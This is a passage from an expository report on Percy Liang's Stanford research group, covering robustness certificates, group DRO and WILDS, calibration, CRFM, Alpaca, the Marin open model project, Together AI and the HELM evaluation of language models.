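Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, gave an outside assessment of the follow-up. He studied when a semidefinite certificate of this type is exact, meaning that its limit matches an attack that exists. For a slightly modified version of the attack problem, he proved that the certificate is generally exact for one hidden layer, under mild assumptions, and explained why it is usually too pessimistic for several. The digit results fit this pattern, since the gap between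 the attack and the certificate is widest for the four-layer network. Zhang also noted that when a pessimistic certificate gives a poor result for a network that seems robust, nobody can tell whether the network has a hidden weakness or the proof is just loose.

### Small networks and narrow attacks

These certificates covered only very small networks. MNIST images have 784 pixels, and none of the networks in the follow-up had more than 500 hidden units. Even on MNIST, the best image classifiers used convolutional networks, which scan an image for the same small patterns at every position. Raghunathan and colleagues could in principle rewrite a convolutional network in a form that their method could handle, but the result would have been too large for the solvers of the time. They hoped that faster solvers would help. In the same year, Tjeng and Tedrake certified a convolutional network at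 4.4% error by improving an exact search.

The certificates also cover only attacks that make small changes to each pixel. Shifting a digit two pixels to the left changes many pixels by far more than 0.1, so the proof doesn't apply, though any person would read the same digit. Raghunathan and colleagues acknowledged this limit, noting that many successful attacks make visible but innocent-looking changes, or reword a text without altering its meaning. They had chosen the small-change problem because it was precisely defined but still unsolved, and they expected the mathematics to be useful for other kinds of attack. Their method does work for any attack that linear and quadratic conditions can describe, such as one that limits the total change to the image instead of the change to each pixel.

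A proof is more obviously useful when it concerns something engineers already want to know. Stanford HAI's *Progress Toward Safe and Reliable AI* (2019) describes how other researchers, some of them at Stanford, checked a neural network based on an early version of a collision-avoidance system for drones. In one scenario, another drone approaches from the left and the network should advise a strong right turn. The researchers proved in an hour and a half that it does so in every case. In a more complicated scenario, they spent 11 hours and found a case where the network gave the wrong advice, an error that a later network corrected. The safety requirement here came from the task, whereas on MNIST, ε = 0.1 was a convenient stand-in for "a change too small to matter".

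### Group DRO and the birds

A model can also fail badly without an attacker. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds to study one way this happens. They placed photographed birds on new backgrounds and trained a model to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appeared over water and most landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A model that got all 56 wrong and everything else right would be 98.8% accurate, so a model could score very well by relying mainly on the background.

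Group DRO applies minimax training to groups of examples, here the four combinations of bird and background. Instead of the average loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are, it minimises the loss of the worst group:

minimise over θ: the maximum over groups g of [ average loss of model θ on group g ]

The training program keeps a weight for each group. When a group's loss is high, its weight goes up, so its examples have more influence on the model. The weighting adds less than 5% to the running time.

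When Sagawa and colleagues first applied group DRO to large neural networks with the usual settings, it mostly failed. It raised accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9%, but made no difference on a dataset of celebrity faces and almost none on a language task. The networks were large enough to memorise the training data, so ordinary training already gave them nearly perfect training accuracy on every group, including the 56 waterbirds on land. The worst group's loss was therefore close to zero, which left group DRO almost nothing to improve. The networks made mistakes only on new images, because what they had memorised about the 56 birds did not carry over to others.

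Group DRO did little until Sagawa and colleagues added regularization, which restricts a model so that it can't fit its training data perfectly. They either increased the penalty on large weights, by a factor of 10,000 for Waterbirds, or stopped training early. The model then had to make some mistakes in training, and the objective determined where. With ordinary training, the mistakes were concentrated in the small groups. Under the stronger penalty, ordinary training's accuracy on the worst group of birds fell to 21.3%, while group DRO's reached 84.6%.

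The researchers also adjusted for small groups, which memorisation harms most. They added C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples, where C is a constant they chose, so that training gives more weight to the groups with the least data. This raised the worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while the average fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

The table below shows the results after a wider search over these settings. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy. "Upweighting" is a simpler method in which the training program draws examples from every group equally often.

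| Dataset | Ordinary training | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

On Waterbirds, group DRO lowered average accuracy by 3.5 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 27.7 points. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the model had to judge whether a person's hair was blond, and blond men made up only 1,387 of the 162,770 training examples. In MultiNLI, the model had to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. People who wrote the contradictions often used words such as "never", so a model can learn to treat those words as a sign of contradiction. The smallest group contained pairs whose second sentence uses such a word but follows from the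 first.

### Group labels and simpler methods

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example. These labels were easy to get for Waterbirds because Sagawa and colleagues had chosen the backgrounds themselves. A hospital or a bank may not have recorded the relevant trait, may be unable to use it for privacy reasons, or may not know which trait matters. The last case is the most serious, because the method can only protect against a failure that someone already suspects.

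Sagawa and colleagues had a partial answer. The model needs the labels only during training, and their additional experiments suggested that it still does well when the groups are somewhat wrong. Liang and Hashimoto had also worked on a version without labels in 2018, which Stanford HAI summarises. It gives more weight to examples with a high loss, on the theory that a neglected minority will be among them. But training a model for every possible mixture of examples may include many mixtures that would never occur and make the model do worse on the ones that do, which is why Sagawa and colleagues preferred groups based on prior knowledge.

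Researchers later found that simpler methods compete with group DRO on tests of this kind. One method balances the data so that each group or class has equal influence, then trains as usual. Another trains a network in the ordinary way, then refits only its last layer on a small balanced set. If refitting works, the network had already learned to recognise the birds but was relying too heavily on the background to classify them.

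There were already signs of this in the original results. Upweighting achieved 24.3 of the 27.7 points that group DRO gained on Waterbirds, and 35.5 of the 41.1 points on CelebA. It failed only on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues also explained mathematically why the two methods could differ. When the loss is convex, some fixed set of weights will always give the same model as group DRO, but for the non-convex losses of neural networks there may be no such set. This shows that a gap can exist, but not that it is large. Their more lasting contribution was probably to show that a network can have excellent average accuracy and perfect training accuracy while failing on a particular group almost half the time, and that the usual tests won't reveal this.

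### WILDS

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset, and success on it might not carry over to changes in data that occur naturally. Pang Wei Koh and Shiori Sagawa, who had led the group DRO work, made this point about their own field in *WILDS* (2020). They and their colleagues assembled ten datasets of real changes with help from specialists in medicine, ecology, chemistry and other subjects. Each change had to lower the accuracy of standard models substantially and reflect a real use, and the training data had to be varied enough that a better method might succeed.

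In some of the datasets, the test data comes from places the model has never encountered. In one, for example, the model is trained on tissue slides from some hospitals and tested on slides from another, where the laboratory may stain tissue differently. In CivilComments, the model has seen all the groups before, and the test measures how well it does on the group where it performs worst. Other datasets combine the two kinds of test. The table gives the results of ordinary training in distribution (without the change) and out of distribution (with it), followed by group DRO's result with the change. Higher is better in every row, but the rows use different measures and can't be compared with each other.

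| Dataset and task | What changes | In distribution | Out of distribution | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam: animals in photographs | Camera | 47.0 | 31.0 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17: tumours in tissue | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1: genetic treatment of cells | Laboratory batch | 39.8 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA: properties of molecules | Molecular structure | 34.4 | 27.2 | 22.4 |
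| GlobalWheat: wheat heads in fields | Country | 63.3 | 49.6 | 47.9 |
| CivilComments: toxic comments | Group mentioned | 92.2 | 56.0 | 70.0 |
| FMoW: land use from satellites | Year and region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap: wealth from satellites | Country, town or country area | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Amazon: star ratings from reviews | Reviewer | 71.9 | 53.8 | 53.3 |
| Py150: code completion | Software project | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 |

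Measuring these gaps takes care. The wheat model was trained on European fields and tested mainly on North American ones. If wheat grows more densely in the test fields, its heads are harder to pick out, and any model would do worse there regardless of its training data. Koh and colleagues therefore trained a comparison model on a mixture of both kinds of field and tested it on the same photographs. It did better, so most of the gap came from the unfamiliar setting. They made this kind of comparison for four of the ten datasets, including the wheat one, and less strict comparisons for the other six, in some cases because they had too little data. For CivilComments and Amazon, the in-distribution figure is the average over everyone, so the gap measures how unevenly the model performs across people rather than how well it performs in a new setting.

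Group DRO did worse than ordinary training on nine of the ten datasets, though on some of them the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. It helped only on CivilComments, the only dataset that purely tested the problem it was designed for, and even there it closed well under half of the gap. Two methods from other researchers did little better. This negative result is valuable partly because the people who reported it had good reason to want group DRO to succeed. Koh and colleagues argued that all three methods had been designed mostly for other problems, and that WILDS offered more varied training data than earlier collections, which new methods might learn to use.

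WILDS doesn't measure how often a change of setting harms a model, because Koh and colleagues selected datasets in which it did. They reported that they left out others because accuracy held up, including one on recognising objects seen from cars in different places and one on judging the tone of reviews across product categories. A collection for testing new methods has to contain unsolved problems, but a reader who took the performance gaps in its ten datasets as typical would be too pessimistic about machine learning in general.

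### Calibration and fine-tuning

Liang's interest in models that indicate when they may be wrong continued in the group's work on calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Part of that work was on measuring calibration. Researchers usually sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. Suppose that in one bin, a model is 71% confident in half of the predictions and right on 79% of them, and 79% confident in the other half and right on 71%. Both averages are 75%, so the model looks perfectly calibrated in that bin even though both confidence levels are wrong. The standard check can therefore understate the error, and the group worked on corrections whose remaining error can be measured reliably. These corrections don't solve the problem that WILDS was built to expose, because even a well-calibrated model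 may lose its calibration when the data changes.

The group also found that fine-tuning can distort the features a model has already learned. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a narrow task after it has trained on a large body of data. The features are internal measurements, learned in the earlier training, that are useful for many kinds of input. Fine-tuning adjusts them to suit the new examples and can make them less useful for other inputs, so the model improves on data like its new training set but gets worse on other data. Training only the last layer leaves the features unchanged, and doing this before adjusting the rest of the network reduces the damage. The result was relevant well beyond robustness research because fine-tuning a large existing model had by then become the normal way to build a smaller application.

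### The four topics of 2017 and the larger models since

Of the four topics that Liang proposed to Open Philanthropy, robustness against attacks produced the clearest results, and "knowing what you don't know" produced the calibration work. The certificates and experiments have little bearing on the other two, verifying implementations and giving a system its goals in natural language. A robustness certificate is a proof about a network's weights, so it wouldn't reveal a bug in the program running the network. None of the work involved natural-language goals. Liang had committed only to starting on a subset of the topics, so this was not a failure to deliver. WILDS, the fine-tuning result and group DRO concern distribution shift, which was not on the 2017 list.

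Liang was also right to expect progress that experiments could verify. The limit fell from 35% to 20%, and anyone could run group DRO on new data and see it fall short. It is less clear whether the same principles help with much more capable systems. A certificate requires an exact description of what the attacker may do. Someone who wants a chatbot to ignore its safety rules can reword a request, invent a story around it or spread it over several messages, and there is no agreed measure by which all of these changes are "small". In 2026 developers and outside testers still judge the resistance of large language models mainly by attacking them. Image classifiers were in the same position in 2017, when an attack could prove a weakness but its failure was very little evidence of robustness.

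A model trained on much of the public web has seen far more settings than any model in WILDS, so fewer inputs are new to it. But Koh and colleagues could measure how much performance fell under distribution shift because they knew which cameras and hospitals were in the training data. Outsiders rarely know what a commercial model was trained on, so when it does well on an unusual test, they often can't tell whether it handled something new or had seen the material before.

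## The move to foundation models and the models the group built

Each model that Koh and colleagues tested performed a single task. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI introduced in mid-2020, would attempt almost any task a user could put into words. OpenAI did not release the model's parameters or training data. Within about a year, Liang and his colleagues were setting up a centre at Stanford to study models of this kind, and they later trained several of their own.

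### Liang's reaction to GPT-3

Liang gave his fullest account of the change in a 2022 episode of the *CS224U Podcast*, an interview with Christopher Potts, a Stanford colleague who later received an Open Philanthropy grant for interpretability. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, yet it could summarise documents, translate, answer questions and reformat dates. Liang told Potts, "I would not have started a center based on BERT," although that earlier Google model had raised scores on many benchmarks.

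In-context learning persuaded him. A user can show the model a few film reviews labelled positive or negative, and it will infer the task and label the next review without further training. In early 2023 Liang told No Priors, a podcast about the AI industry, that the idea of a task, central to AI research, was beginning to dissolve. This was a problem for his group's earlier methods. Group DRO needs a list of groups and a right answer for every example, and nobody can provide these for everything people might ask of GPT-3.

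He said he had come to these models reluctantly. Semantic parsing had accustomed him to programs that are correct by construction. Years of work on adversarial examples had shown him how easily other models broke, and had left him "very pessimistic" about completely robust guarantees for large models. He thought the usual remedy, training a model not to repeat each bad behaviour that someone finds, was reactive, since the model might then do something else bad and nobody knew how many corrections would be enough.

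These remarks are the best evidence that the robustness research influenced the group's later work. If nobody can prove that a large model is safe, it becomes more important to test it widely and publish the results, and Liang told Potts that a university was well placed to do this. But he was looking back on his decision, and he didn't claim that his pessimism about proofs was the reason for it.

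### The first grant, the centre and the renewal

The centre began when Liang half-seriously asked Chris Ré, another Stanford professor, why they shouldn't train a GPT-3 at Stanford. Fei-Fei Li, Christopher Manning and others at HAI soon joined the conversation. They decided that a copy of the model would be impressive but would make too little use of the university's lawyers, doctors, economists and philosophers. In spring 2021 Liang talked to people across the campus and found that many were already working on such models or wanted to.

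Open Philanthropy's first multi-year grant ended in July 2021. Stanford HAI's *Introducing the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM)* (2021) announced the centre on 18 August, when it already involved more than 175 researchers from over ten departments. Open Philanthropy renewed its support for Liang in November.

Only the first grant came early enough to have contributed to the centre's founding, and it covered only a small part of Liang's research time. In the two interviews, he credited GPT-3, his colleagues and the enthusiasm he found at Stanford, and did not mention Open Philanthropy. This omission is weak evidence against the grant's influence, because people often leave funders out of interviews. He did tell No Priors that he had been in touch with people who think about existential risk from AI, and that he perhaps saw the world differently from them.

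When Open Philanthropy renewed its funding, Liang was already publicly directing a centre for large models, and the funder had probably heard about the plan earlier, in its regular conversations with him. The change of direction evidently didn't deter it. It may have thought the centre valuable in itself, or it may have cared only about the safety research that Liang would do alongside it.

### The 2021 report on opportunities and risks

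The centre launched with a 200-page report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, by more than 100 Stanford researchers. Rishi Bommasani, one of Liang's doctoral students, was the first author and Liang was the last. Potts complained in the interview that people on Twitter had attributed the report to the entire computer science department, when much of it came from elsewhere on campus.

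Bommasani and colleagues organised their argument around emergence and homogenization. Emergence means that a system's behaviour arises from training instead of from explicit design. Homogenization means that many applications come to rely on the same methods, and eventually on the same model. They thought both had increased with each stage of machine learning:

| Stage | What emerges from training | What becomes uniform |
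|---|---|---|
| Early machine learning | How to perform a task | The learning algorithm |
| Deep learning | The features useful for the task | The design of the network |
| Foundation models | Abilities such as in-context learning | The model itself |

The two trends are riskier together. If a hospital, a bank and a school all build software on one model, an improvement to the model may help all three, but a fault may also reach all three. The developer may not know about the fault, because the model's abilities emerged from training. A shortcut like the reliance on backgrounds that caused errors in one Waterbirds classifier could cause errors in thousands of applications if it occurred in a widely used foundation model.

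Sagawa, Koh and Hashimoto helped write the chapter on robustness, which continued the earlier research on distribution shift. They pointed to evidence that models first trained on broad data often perform better in new settings than models trained only for one task. They did not expect broad training to solve the problem, because a model can still learn misleading correlations and still fails on events that happened after its training data was collected.

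A separate chapter on AI safety and alignment covered failures in unfamiliar situations and goals that developers specify badly, the two causes of accidents that Karnofsky had described in 2016. Emergence added a further difficulty, because developers may not know which dangers to test for if a larger model can gain abilities that nobody planned. The report therefore put catastrophic risk on the centre's agenda, though in one of more than two dozen chapters, alongside others on law, education, inequality and the environment.

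### Objections to the name and the centre

Critics responded within weeks. Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, called the models "castles in the air" at the centre's workshop that August. He argued that intelligence starts with seeing, touching and moving, as it does in infants, and that a model trained on text has no such grounding for its words.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, objected in an essay that September. They thought Stanford had given a grand new name to pretrained models that were still too unreliable to build on. They argued that a foundation should support reasoning about time, space and cause, but that these models picked up statistical patterns without dependable knowledge of the world. Bommasani and colleagues had themselves admitted in the report that nobody yet knew whether the foundation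 was trustworthy.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, worried that the centre reflected the industry's preference for ever more data and computing power, while related fields that could contribute were short of funding.

Bommasani and Liang replied that the name described the models' role in other systems, not their quality. A foundation is unfinished on its own, people build other things on it, and a bad one weakens whatever they build. They had avoided "foundational" because it would suggest that the models supply the basic principles of AI. This answers the charge of boasting, but most readers will still hear some praise in "foundation".

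Liang conceded much of the scientific point. He told Potts that foundation models lacked something fundamental, which he described as logic and mathematical grounding, and he told No Priors that he hoped the field would no longer be using the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, in ten years. He argued that the models should be studied because they were spreading regardless. Bender's objection is harder to answer, because a centre can study an approach critically and still draw students and money towards it. Liang said in 2022 that all his attention was on foundation models.

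### The centre's first models

In the announcement, Stanford HAI complained that companies held most of the expertise and computing power needed to train foundation models, and often kept the code and data private. The centre therefore planned to build open tools for training them. According to Stanford HAI's *Percy Liang on the Center for Research on Foundation Models* (2022), the centre released a substantial software library for this in its first year.

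The group's early models were small. It trained BioMedLM on biomedical articles with the company MosaicML, and for a time the model had the best results on a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam. Google then beat it with a model that Liang said was about 200 times the size.

Alpaca reached a far larger audience. Rohan Taori and colleagues, including Liang and Hashimoto, released it on 13 March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT. Companies had learned to make language models follow instructions, but academics could not examine how the best ones worked. Taori and colleagues wanted a comparable model that a university could afford.

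The group began with the smallest of Meta's LLaMA models, which had 7 billion parameters. LLaMA had learned to continue text, so a question might elicit more questions instead of an answer. To train it further, they needed many examples of instructions with good responses. They gave 175 examples written by people to one of OpenAI's models and had it generate 52,000 more in the same style, for less than $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA on these took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100.

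Five of the students who had built Alpaca then compared its answers to short, ordinary requests with those of the OpenAI model, without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. It also made plain mistakes, such as naming Dar es Salaam, rather than Dodoma, as the capital of Tanzania.

The $600 didn't include what Meta had spent training LLaMA or what OpenAI had spent developing the model that wrote the examples. Alpaca showed that someone who already has a capable base model can cheaply make it behave like an assistant. Later in 2023, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT in this way picked up its style much better than its factual accuracy, and that the style easily fooled human judges.

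Taori and colleagues published the examples and the code, but restricted Alpaca to academic research because Meta's licence for LLaMA forbade commercial use, OpenAI's terms forbade using its output to develop competing models, and the team had not built adequate safety measures. The team also put up a public demonstration with a filter for harmful content, but took it down about a week later. Stanford said that the demonstration had largely served its purpose, that hosting it was expensive and that the filters were inadequate. The code and examples remained available, and other people had already copied them.

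### How Marin works

With Alpaca, the group had released a recipe for the last and cheapest stage of training. Liang and David Hall, a Stanford engineer, started Marin in 2024 to carry out the whole process in public. Kilaru and Hall (2025), in *Stanford's Marin foundation model*, called Marin an "open lab", where anyone could follow the data, code and experiments as well as download the finished model.

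The Marin team starts an experiment by opening a public page on GitHub, the code-sharing website, where it records its progress and mistakes. Before a large run, the team trains a series of much smaller models, plots how their loss falls as computing power increases, and extends the curve to predict the large model's loss. It publishes this forecast in advance and then broadcasts the run's measurements live, so anyone can see whether the forecast was right. A company that announces a finished model can instead choose which results to mention.

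The first goal was to match Meta's Llama 3.1 8B using 512 processor cores that Google had lent. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, reported that Marin 8B matched or beat Llama on 16 of 19 tests. Training the next model, with 32 billion parameters, went less smoothly. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that one person kept the run going on most days. The run used spare processors that Google could take back at any time, and the loss kept jumping. Outsiders watching the run disagreed about how serious the jumps were, and some said the project was "doomed", according to Marin's retrospective. The team eventually changed part of the network's design, moved to more stable machines and finished the run.

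Hall concluded that the project could go no further with one full-time employee and borrowed equipment. In 2025 Marin joined Open Athena, a nonprofit founded to give universities access to the most advanced AI, and its full-time staff grew from one to ten.

Its later models are mixtures of experts, which send each piece of text through only a few of their many sub-networks and so use only a small fraction of their parameters at a time. The name 535B-A23B means that the model has 535 billion parameters in total and uses 23 billion at a time.

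| Model | What the team reports |
|---|---|
| Marin 8B | Matched or beat Llama 3.1 8B on 16 of 19 tests |
| Marin 32B | Completed after repeated jumps in the loss |
| 129B-A16B | Loss within 1% of the forecast |
| 67B-A2B, "Snowball" | Released 29 October 2026; better than Marin 32B on the tests published with that model |
| 535B-A23B | Finished pretraining on 5 November 2026 |

Snowball is the best guide to Marin's standing in late 2026, because the team also put it through post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, gave the team's own estimate that Snowball was nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Feuer attributed some of the difficulty to a shortage of good public data for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Other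 new laboratories had bought private data.

Through their foundation, Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, and his wife Lori donated the computing power for the 535-billion-parameter model. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) gave 1 December as the end date for pretraining, so the run finished almost four weeks early. It covered 18 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. On a standard estimate of six calculations per active parameter per token, it took about 20 times as much computation as Snowball, but only about twice as much as Marin 32B, which used all its parameters for every token.

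*Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) illustrates what the openness provides. In about one trial run in ten, an error in a calculation split across several processors very occasionally made the size of the network's final layer collapse. In other trials, raising the learning rate for one layer by a fifth caused growing instability, although the original setting had looked fine. Large companies presumably find many such faults but seldom publish them, so newcomers have to find them again.

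Marin is also less of a Stanford project than it was. Open Athena employs all the engineers who work on it full-time. Liang co-created Marin and still advocates for it publicly, but the 2026 models are at most partly the work of his Stanford group.

### Liang's role at Together AI

Liang also co-founded Together AI, which rents out computing power and runs open models for paying customers. He told No Priors that he and his partners started it because computing power was the main bottleneck for foundation models, while many machines stood idle. Training usually happens in data centres with very fast connections between processors. Ordinary connections are at least a hundred times slower, so the company worked on compressing the data that machines exchange and scheduling the work around the delays. Liang gave most of the credit for this to Ré and another colleague.

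He said academics would pool their machines and draw on the pool when they needed it, and businesses would pay to adapt and run open models. The company was also preparing an open chatbot, built on a model from the volunteer research group EleutherAI. The speaker biography for Liang's April 2026 talk, *Marin*, still lists him as a co-founder of Together AI and of a second company, Simile AI.

Liang helped to found Together AI, which gives him a commercial interest in the use of open models, a subject on which he also speaks as an academic. If more organisations use open models, the company has more potential customers. It has also given computing time to CRFM, which Liang directs. There is no sign that his opinions came from the business. CRFM made open tools a major aim in August 2021, the year before Together AI started. But readers of his arguments for open models should know about his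 commercial interest.

### Capabilities and safety research

In 2022 Liang described training models as a means of doing research on them. Some behaviour appears only in fairly large models, so researchers who want to study it need a large model whose internals they can examine. He told Potts that Stanford would never compete with OpenAI or Google, and that 20 billion parameters would be enough for much of this research, rather than 175 or 500 billion. Marin's latest model has 535 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion at once, which is close to Liang's figure.

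Marin's design makes some safety research easier. Outsiders can see how the team assembled the training data, which commercial developers rarely allow. They can also compare copies of the model saved at different points in training to find out when a behaviour first appeared. Repeating something like the WILDS experiments on a large language model would require this kind of information.

However, the project's stated goals are mostly about capabilities. Dial lists three for the 535-billion-parameter run: to produce the best model possible by December, to show that Marin can train large models stably and predictably, and to provide a base for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Safety research is not among them, though it could benefit from all three. Marin warns in its model card that the 32-billion-parameter model "has not undergone safety tuning or evaluation". Hall reports that the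 design of the 129-billion-parameter model made training 3.6 times as fast in practice as the team's earlier method. Faster training lets anyone, including people with no interest in safety, build a better model for the same money.

The forecasts are useful for both purposes, but they predict loss, which is an average over a lot of text. A model's loss can be within 1% of the forecast and the model can still gain an ability that nobody predicted, the danger that Bommasani and colleagues associated with emergence.

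The group probably did little to raise the abilities of the most advanced models. Alpaca imitated an existing OpenAI model, and Snowball is behind other open models of its size. The group had more effect on how many people could build and adapt models, since a student with a few hundred dollars could follow Alpaca's recipe, and Marin documents far more expensive work in enough detail for others to repeat it. Some of the group's work after Alpaca was closer to safety research. With AlpacaFarm, later in 2023, the group used language models in place of human judges, which made it much cheaper to study how models learn from human preferences. Developers use that kind of training to make models both less harmful and more useful, so even this work wasn't purely safety research.

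No Open Philanthropy grant to Liang's group mentions Alpaca or Marin. The three-year renewal was in effect when the group released Alpaca and started Marin, and its purpose was broad enough to cover some of the people involved. However, the known support for Marin came from Google, Open Athena and the Huang Foundation. Open Philanthropy may have contributed to the group's model-building, but others supplied the computing power that the work needed most.

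## HELM and the standard testing of language models

In 2022 it was often impossible to tell which of two language models was better, because developers reported results on different tests. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues counted 405 datasets across the published evaluations of major models. The developers of Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had not reported results on any of the same tests. A few models, including one with 100 billion parameters from the Russian company Yandex, apparently had no public results.

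Even when developers used the same test, they ran it differently. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, some fine-tuned their model for the task and others only prompted it. The details of the prompting also varied, which can change a model's score a great deal.

With HELM, the group tried to put every model through the same tests under the same conditions. Before then, the average model had results on 17.9% of the 16 core tests that Liang and colleagues chose, even counting results that other researchers had published under any conditions. The group raised this to 96.0% for 30 models from 12 organisations, and technical faults with particular models prevented the remaining tests. Ten of the models could be downloaded by anyone, and 17 were available only through a company's online service. Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia gave the group access to the other three, which were private. The evaluation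 took 17 million queries. Those to commercial services would have cost about $38,000, but the companies supplied credits.

### Scenarios and measures

Earlier benchmarks for language models were mostly collections of existing datasets. Liang and colleagues instead began with a taxonomy of what people might want from a language model, then chose the parts they could test. They called each use a scenario and defined it by its task, language and domain (the kind of text, who wrote it and when). Answering questions about present-day doctors' notes in English is one scenario, and detecting abuse in Arabic tweets from Egypt is another.

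HELM took its tasks from the subject areas of a large 2022 conference on language processing and kept those that ordinary users would encounter directly.

| Task | Core scenarios | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 9 | Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) |
| Information retrieval | 2 | Ranking web passages by how well they answer a search |
| Summarisation | 2 | News articles |
| Sentiment analysis | 1 | Film reviews |
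| Toxicity detection | 1 | Online comments (CivilComments) |
| Other classification | 1 | A mixture of unusual sorting tasks |

All 16 scenarios are in English. Starting from a taxonomy makes the gaps visible, and Liang and colleagues listed several, such as text by elderly speakers and text in neglected dialects. They added 26 narrower scenarios on subjects such as reasoning, copyrighted text and disinformation, for a total of 42.

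They chose what to measure in a similar way. They collected the qualities that AI researchers care about and kept those that an outsider can measure by sending text to a model and reading what comes back. This ruled out interpretability, for example, because it requires access to the model's internals. Seven measures remained:

- accuracy: how often the model is right, or how closely its answer matches a reference answer
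- calibration: how well its confidence matches its accuracy
- robustness: its accuracy after small changes to the input
- fairness: its accuracy when the input changes dialect, or mentions people of a different race or gender
- bias: how unevenly its own text mentions different groups or links them to occupations
- toxicity: how much of its text an automatic filter marks as toxic
- efficiency: mainly how long it takes to respond

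Most benchmarks reported only accuracy, but in HELM, Liang and colleagues also measured other properties, such as toxicity. They covered 98 of the 112 possible combinations of core scenario and measure. Most of the other 14 made no sense. For example, a one-letter answer to an exam question can't be toxic.

Liang's group had already studied calibration, robustness and uneven performance across groups. Dimitris Tsipras, one of HELM's major contributors, had an early-career grant from Open Philanthropy for adversarial robustness.

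### From a prompt to a score

One anatomy question in MMLU asks for the word for the body's ability to keep itself in its normal state. The options are anabolism, catabolism, tolerance and homeostasis. HELM's software turns this into a score in four steps:

1. It builds a prompt from a line of instructions, five anatomy questions with their answers, and the new question with its options labelled A to D.
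2. It sends the prompt to the model and asks for the single most probable next token, which should be a letter.
3. It compares the letter with the correct one, D, and records a 1 or a 0.
4. It repeats this for up to 1,000 questions and averages the results.

The group ran every test three times with different solved examples in the prompt to see how much the score depended on them. The software also calculates the other measures from the same test. In the paper's illustration, a model answers 57.1% of questions correctly and has a calibration error of 0.221, which means its confidence differs from its accuracy by about 22 percentage points on average.

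Longer answers are harder to score. The software scores many of them by counting the words they share with a reference answer, so a model can lose marks for a correct answer that is worded differently. The group published every prompt and response, so a reader who doubts a score can check for such cases.

### Robustness by altered inputs

To measure robustness, the software makes several copies of each question with misspellings, changed capital letters or similar changes, and records the model's lowest score across the versions. Suppose a model answers eight of ten questions correctly, but a typing error makes it get two of the eight wrong. Its accuracy is 80% and its robust accuracy is 60%. Group DRO also uses the worst result, but across groups of examples rather than versions of one question.

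A model could do well on this test by ignoring all small changes, so for two scenarios the group also used pairs of texts in which a small edit changes the right answer. For example, a few new words turn a film review from praise into criticism.

Both tests are much weaker than the robustness certificates of 2018, which covered every change within a stated limit. HELM uses a fixed list of ordinary mistakes and does not search for the most harmful one. Liang and colleagues left out deliberate attacks and distribution shift, the two problems on which the group had done most of its robustness research. They left out attacks because finding a damaging one takes many queries to each model, and distribution shift partly because they would have had to know what each model was trained on.

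### Mean win rate

Tests use different units, so Liang and colleagues compared models by mean win rate. For each scenario, this is the share of the other models that a model beats, and the mean win rate is the average over all scenarios:

mean win rate = average over scenarios of [ number of models beaten ÷ number of other models ]

Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) used the same measure in *HELM Lite*, a later version of HELM. They noted that it has a clear meaning even when one test is scored as a percentage and another is not, but that the result depends on which other models are in the comparison. The invented scores below show how large this effect can be.

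| | A | B | C | D (added later) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 80 | 60 | 70 | 50 |
| Medicine | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| Mathematics | 60 | 70 | 50 | 65 |
| Translation | 60 | 70 | 50 | 65 |
| Average score | 70 | 67.5 | 57.5 | 57.5 |
| Mean win rate among A, B and C | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5% | |
| Mean win rate among all four | 66.7% | 75% | 25% | 33.3% |

With three models, A wins six of its eight comparisons and B wins five, so A is ahead. Then a fourth model, D, is added. B beats D on all four tests and A beats it on only two, which gives B nine wins out of 12 and A eight. B takes first place, although neither model has changed and A still has the higher average score.

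Mean win rate also counts a lead of a tenth of a point as much as a lead of 30 points, so small measurement errors can change the ranking. Researchers who used HELM to study how to test models with less computation found that a difference of one place in the ranking was unreliable and that much of HELM's computation was redundant.

### What the 2022 tests found

All the models tested are now obsolete. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was the most accurate, winning more than 90% of its comparisons. A Microsoft and Nvidia model with 530 billion parameters came second. Anthropic's model came third with 52 billion and, like OpenAI's, had been trained to follow instructions. Liang and colleagues took these results as a sign that such training was an efficient way to improve a model, though the models differed in many other respects.

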